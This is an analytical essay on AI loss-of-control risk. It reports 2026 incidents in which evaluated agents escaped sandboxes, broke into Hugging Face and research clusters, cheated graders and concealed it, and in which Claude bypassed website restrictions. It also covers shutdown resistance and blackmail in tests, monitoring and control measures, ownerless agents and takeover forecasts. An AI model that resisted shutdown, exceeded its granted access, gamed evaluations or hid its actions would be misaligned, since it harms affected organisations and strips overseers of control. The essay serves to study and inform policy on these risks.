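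According to Rudaw, a scientific panel advising the United Nations found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down during tests. In earlier Anthropic tests, some models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. More recent case studies from Anthropic describe models that pursued their own motives against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model.

A model might do such things without reasoning from a goal. Anthropic traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If the models were imitating stories, better training might remove the behaviour permanently, but if they were protecting a goal, it might return as models learn to plan further ahead.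 Good results on the old scenarios fit either explanation, since training could have suppressed the behaviour only in situations that resemble the tests.

Developers are aiming for systems that do not act against restrictions. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic's published rules and a draft code from Microsoft AI both require that models never resist being shut down.

### The incidents of 2026

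Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating escaped their test environments and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed such access that month, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. They repaired the affected service and restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access.

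From 11 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended access and eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company failed to act on.

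OpenAI stopped the evaluations, quarantined the main model's weights and delayed large training runs. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, the people on duty must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has also clarified who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation to have arrangements of this kind.

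OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic stresses that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed evidence. But mistaking the real world for a simulation does not fully explain their behaviour. When researchers edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked.

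Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less serious conduct. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data and tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects, notified each agency and briefed the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

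### Finishing a task or trying to survive

These incidents are weak evidence that AI systems want to keep running. They happened mostly during testing or internal use, and the companies stopped them. Ball points out that OpenAI's agents did not copy their weights elsewhere or look for other computers to run on, which they would have had reason to do if they were trying to survive a shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised resource acquisition as separate warning signs. The institute's later *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* identifies unauthorised resource acquisition in the OpenAI incident.

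OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to cheating. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The agents also ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. When OpenAI later put models in the same evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100.

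An agent can defeat a restriction even if it has no wish to survive. Suppose the manufacturer tells its agent to get every supplier paid by Friday, then withdraws its permission to pay on Thursday. An agent that treats the withdrawal as a decision will stop, but one that treats it as a technical fault may look for another way to pay, and the manufacturer has the same problem whatever the agent's motive. OpenAI's agents behaved in the second way after the July repairs. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, which addresses this confusion.

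Some agents also behaved in ways that resembled what Omohundro predicted. They stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". These refusals are encouraging, but they offer limited protection when many agents are running. If 100 agents each had an independent 95% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%.

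The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the incident in September. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices, but is more worried that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It warns that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents, which may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

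Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN's AI panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, also objects to the phrase "going rogue", on the grounds that OpenAI created the conditions in which the agents could widen their access. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, fear that such language could hinder ongoing investigations by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

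OpenAI's own findings give the critics considerable support. The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Better management could probably have prevented the worst of the incident.

The panel's warning still stands, because a monitor that catches agents reasoning openly about cheating may miss agents that hide it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has already fallen behind what AI can do. OpenAI's agents had almost eight weeks between their first unintended access and the alert that led to their discovery. They used that time to look for answers, so the incident doesn't show how well OpenAI could have stopped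 agents that had spent it preparing to survive a shutdown.

### Agents without an owner

Whoever ran the computers could have switched off OpenAI's agents at any time. Ball expects some future agents to pay for their own computing and move between providers, so that nobody owns them and they aren't confined to a single machine. He calls these agents "self-sovereign", a term he takes from AI safety researcher Dawn Song.

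An agent with no owner is the extreme case of a system that resists governance, because no organisation is left to withdraw its access. A regulator can order the manufacturer to stop its payments agent, and the manufacturer can cancel the agent's keys. Even a forgotten agent depends on a company that pays its bills. When an agent has no owner, nobody can receive the order, although people may not depend on the agent and might lose nothing if it disappeared.

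It would still need money. Suppose it costs $50 a day to run, earns $40 a day from online work and has $1,000 saved. It would run out of money after 100 days. Ball suspects that competition among agents would push pay for lawful work down to the cost of running them, and that many would turn to crime. He says he is deeply uncertain how many of them there would be.

Ball is much more certain that such agents will exist, and calls their arrival inevitable. He argues that today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities, many of which make agents useful to businesses. That usefulness gives a company a reason to let an agent buy computing, but not to give up the account that pays for it. His claim that some people intend to release ownerless agents is more troubling, since one successful release might be enough. But he doesn't name these people, and intending to release a self-supporting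 agent is much easier than making one that lasts.

He opposes a complete ban because he thinks it would push law-abiding agents into crime. Instead, he proposes that every agent carry a permanent identifier, usually linked to a responsible person. Ownerless agents would have their own identifiers, so that authorities could freeze a criminal agent's assets and bar it from legitimate business. Ownerless agents would also face limits on buying property or operating physical equipment.

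Under the proposal, the power to withdraw access passes from an owner to the agent's suppliers, such as cloud companies and payment services. This would work only if nearly all suppliers checked identifiers, because an agent that can move between them needs to find just one that doesn't.

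## How realistic the concern is in the next few years

Ownerless agents are still only a prediction. Other predictions for the next few years range from AI systems overthrowing governments to 2027 looking much like 2025. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they are also forecasting different kinds of events, such as a company being unable to drop its supplier or a government losing power to an AI system.

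### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback, later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and a president who tried to stop them would fare no better than a private citizen fighting the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

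His reasoning concerns what happens inside AI companies. He sees about a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, they will build superintelligence within a year through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research. He thinks the developers would probably lose control of what they were building at some point. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that one reason for this fear is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading.

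Christiano also doubts that companies would notice the danger in time, or find it easy to stop if they did. Their security is too weak to keep a rival from stealing a powerful model or the methods behind it, so one company's pause might not stop anyone else. He wants them to halt work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes the takeover scenario as a far larger version of the Hugging Face incident, one in which agents inside an AI company take control of the company, copy themselves out and seize the infrastructure of the internet.

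The forecast depends on two uncertain numbers, the chance that superintelligence is developed and the chance that it then takes over. Christiano expects a takeover risk well above 10% if developers go at full speed, the chance of superintelligence within a year is one in three, and no weaker AI could take over. That implies a new superintelligence would take over more than 30% of the time. Someone who accepts the 30% but puts the chance of superintelligence at 2% gets a risk of 0.6%.

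Dependence plays almost no part in Christiano's argument. A system could escape from a developer's data centre before any company had come to rely on it or lost the staff who could do its work. Evidence that companies can easily remove their agents therefore doesn't rebut him. A manufacturer could also find itself stuck with its payments agent even if Christiano is wrong.

Others who expect trouble in the near term put more weight on deployment. Stix and colleagues think competition will keep expanding agents' access until society reaches a state of vulnerability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same competitive pressure on firms that find limiting an agent's permissions slow or expensive.

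### What the international assessments found

That report has wider backing than any single forecaster's view. More than 100 independent experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. On severe loss of control, it finds that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Models show early signs of the relevant abilities, such as telling a test from real use, but researchers have seen these signs mostly in laboratories, where the models usually fail in basic ways or reveal what they are doing.

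The report describes a disagreement among experts about future loss of control but does not settle it. Some consider it implausible because they think systems will never develop the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. All three matter because severe loss of control would require a capable system, a harmful tendency and an environment that gives the system an opportunity to act on it.

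The report's statement about current systems is now a year old, since its evidence stops before December 2025. Agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By December 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The chapter also mostly does not cover passive loss of control, the kind closest to lock-in.

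The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a more worrying conclusion in September 2026. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that the OpenAI incident had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not treat its uncertainty about a severe loss of control as evidence that systems will stay controllable. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

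### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for expecting slower change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They describe AI as a tool, predict that its effects will take decades to spread, and recommend treating it as something people can and should control.

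"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new methods from the development of products, the decision to use those products, and their spread through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change in workplaces. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. AI products face a similar delay because much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and each organisation may have to learn separately how to use the products.

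Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are most serious. They earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a suspect will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the problem first.

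Organisations also have their own reasons to keep control of AI agents, because expensive mistakes are bad for business. Narayanan and Kapoor list familiar methods of control, including audits, fail-safes and least privilege, and expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

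For catastrophic risks, they prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to policies that try to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy skills that other defences need
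- steps that would help however AI develops
- steps suited to a world in which people remain in control

Their reason is that restricting access has a single point of failure. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train a powerful model, the policy fails, and a society with no other defences is exposed. Resilience relies on several defences. The manufacturer's two trained clerks, for example, would help whether its agent had been hacked, banned or discontinued.

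The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including slow adoption, speed limits on progress and the sufficiency of control without alignment. Slow adoption is also only partly reassuring about lock-in, because the friction that delays an organisation's dependence on AI may later help to preserve it. A factory owner who needs decades to reorganise a plant around electric motors can't quickly go back to steam. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

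### How that view fared in 2026

The two writers have since qualified their position. In 2025 they held that even AI systems able to improve themselves would not overturn it, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The change is modest, but Christiano thinks self-improvement may be close.

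*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. It lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. It also acknowledges that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs.

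The Pentagon's experience with Claude counts against the prediction that adoption will be slow where mistakes are grave. Within about two years of first using Claude, the military had put it into a system that prioritised targets. But people took each action, and the department later removed the model. Both facts fit the claim that organisations keep control.

The OpenAI incident counts more against their view. As they would expect, familiar safeguards might well have been enough, but one of the world's best-funded AI companies failed to apply them properly, which suggests that control may be possible but not easy. They also wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, yet this breach happened during a test. The claim holds only if "deployment" includes a developer's internal use, in which case laboratories need some of the same protection as hospitals and power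 grids.

Their warning about drastic government action has held up better. They think such action needs strong justification when it restricts activity before any harm occurs, burdens people who wouldn't cause harm, and bypasses normal procedure. The June directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came close to doing all three. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

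### How far AI has entered work

Adoption figures are relevant to lock-in because an organisation is unlikely to depend on something it hardly uses. Three recent surveys measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported the Bureau's figures in December 2026. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November, covers employees. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, asked companies whether AI had affected their operating profit.

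| What the survey measured | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI (Census Bureau) | Reported December 2026 | About 25% |
| US computing and publishing firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | Reported December 2026 | Above 60% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
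| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey) | Published August 2026 | 37%, unchanged |

The Gallup figures fit the idea that many people can use AI without using it much. Gallup's 53% includes people who ask a chatbot for help only three times a year, and fewer than a third of the 53% use AI every day. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a similar point with older data from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

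AI use can also spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a different survey in which the share of US workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% to 46% between December 2024 and mid-2025.

Profit is an imperfect guide to how much companies depend on AI. Nearly two-thirds report no effect on profit in McKinsey's result, but giving up AI could hurt more of them financially than that figure suggests. If the manufacturer saves $1 million with its payments agent and competition forces it to cut prices by the same amount, its profit stays the same. It would still lose money if the agent disappeared, because it couldn't easily raise its prices again.

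### Deep reliance in a few places

National averages can also miss the organisations that matter most. Suppose a country has 1,000 banks, and three of them handle 80% of all payments. If only those three hand their payments to AI agents and shut down their old payment systems, the adoption rate is 0.3%, yet most payments depend on AI. If instead 600 small banks use a chatbot to draft letters, the adoption rate is 60%, but no payments depend on it.

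Reliance on AI is probably deepest in software development. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Programmers can often switch to another model, so they rely mainly on AI in general rather than on a particular model. This reliance would become harder to reverse if new programmers who use AI learn less about finding errors, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests.

Power grids pose a different problem because some decisions must be made faster than a person can act. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) would fully automate tasks such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, require human approval before an AI system restores service after a failure, and leave people to set the goals and limits in a crisis. Even a trained control-room crew couldn't take over the fastest tasks, so the operator needs a simpler automatic system as a fallback.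 The international guidance they discuss includes non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. The paper doesn't measure how many grids already rely on AI.

In finance, the history of automated trading is fairly encouraging. High-speed trading programs are thought to have contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, and regulators responded with new rules, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Markets relied heavily on these programs, but regulators could restrict them without removing them. The medical evidence mostly concerns single tools, such as Epic's sepsis detector and the colonoscopy software. A hospital can switch either off and still treat patients, although the Polish study suggests its doctors might perform worse for a while.

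Military systems may be harder to untangle. In *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, Csernatoni (2026) argues that people may remain formally responsible while the practical ability to understand and intervene is spread across operators, companies, cloud providers and public authorities. The Pentagon's removal of Claude tested this only for one model that mostly answered questions, not for groups of agents that act on their own.

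None of this shows how many banks, hospitals or grid operators couldn't work without AI. To find out, a regulator would have to ask each of them how long it could keep operating with its AI systems switched off, then check some of the answers with a drill.

### Three separate forecasts

The Pentagon has already become locked in to an AI supplier, at least temporarily. Lock-in will probably become common within a few years among organisations that build dozens of workflows around one supplier. Many of them should be able to switch with money and a few months' work, and coding agents may make switching cheaper. Many other companies abandon AI projects too early to become locked in.

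A second forecast is that a whole sector will become so dependent on AI that regulators won't dare to act. This requires much more than the first. Many organisations, or a few very important ones, must rely on systems with the same fault and have neither a fallback nor a less disruptive remedy, such as a circuit breaker. Only 16% of US employees use AI daily, so this looks unlikely in most sectors before the end of the decade. Fable 5's popularity didn't deter the US government from acting in June 2026, though the government might have hesitated if the model had run payment systems for five years. Software development is the most likely exception, and a few large banks or grid operators could also become this dependent without much effect on national surveys.

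The third forecast, irreversible loss of control, is the hardest to assess. It has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. Slow adoption provides little reassurance if the danger starts inside an AI company. The OpenAI incident makes the early steps of Christiano's scenario more credible, but it supports the later ones much less, such as agents copying themselves to outside computers. A one-year risk estimate of 10% therefore depends mainly on a judgement about how soon superintelligence will arrive.

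| Forecast | What would make it more likely | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in within organisations | More of them miss their own deadlines for removing an agent | Companies change models routinely and pass drills without AI |
| Lock-in across a sector | A regulator leaves a faulty system running because stopping it would be too disruptive | A sector copes with a suspension at short notice |
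| Irreversible loss of control | Agents copy themselves to outside computers or evade a shutdown, or AI research needs much less human work | Developers reliably stop their agents in tests that the agents take for real, or progress towards self-improving AI stalls |

Some headline figures would be of little use to forecasters. If Gallup's 53% rose to 70% through occasional use, neither sector-wide lock-in nor irreversible loss of control would be much more likely. A disappointing new model shouldn't be very reassuring either. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about GPT-5 in AI as Normal Technology, since they had forecast slow change without assuming that capabilities would stop improving.

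Lock-in and irreversible loss of control could occur together at an AI developer. If agents do most of a company's research, stopping them stops most of that research, so a pause is most disruptive just when the company most needs to be able to make one. OpenAI did delay large training runs after the July incident, but by then it knew that its agents had broken into another company. A suspicious passage in an agent's reasoning would be much weaker grounds for the same delay, especially with a rival close behind.
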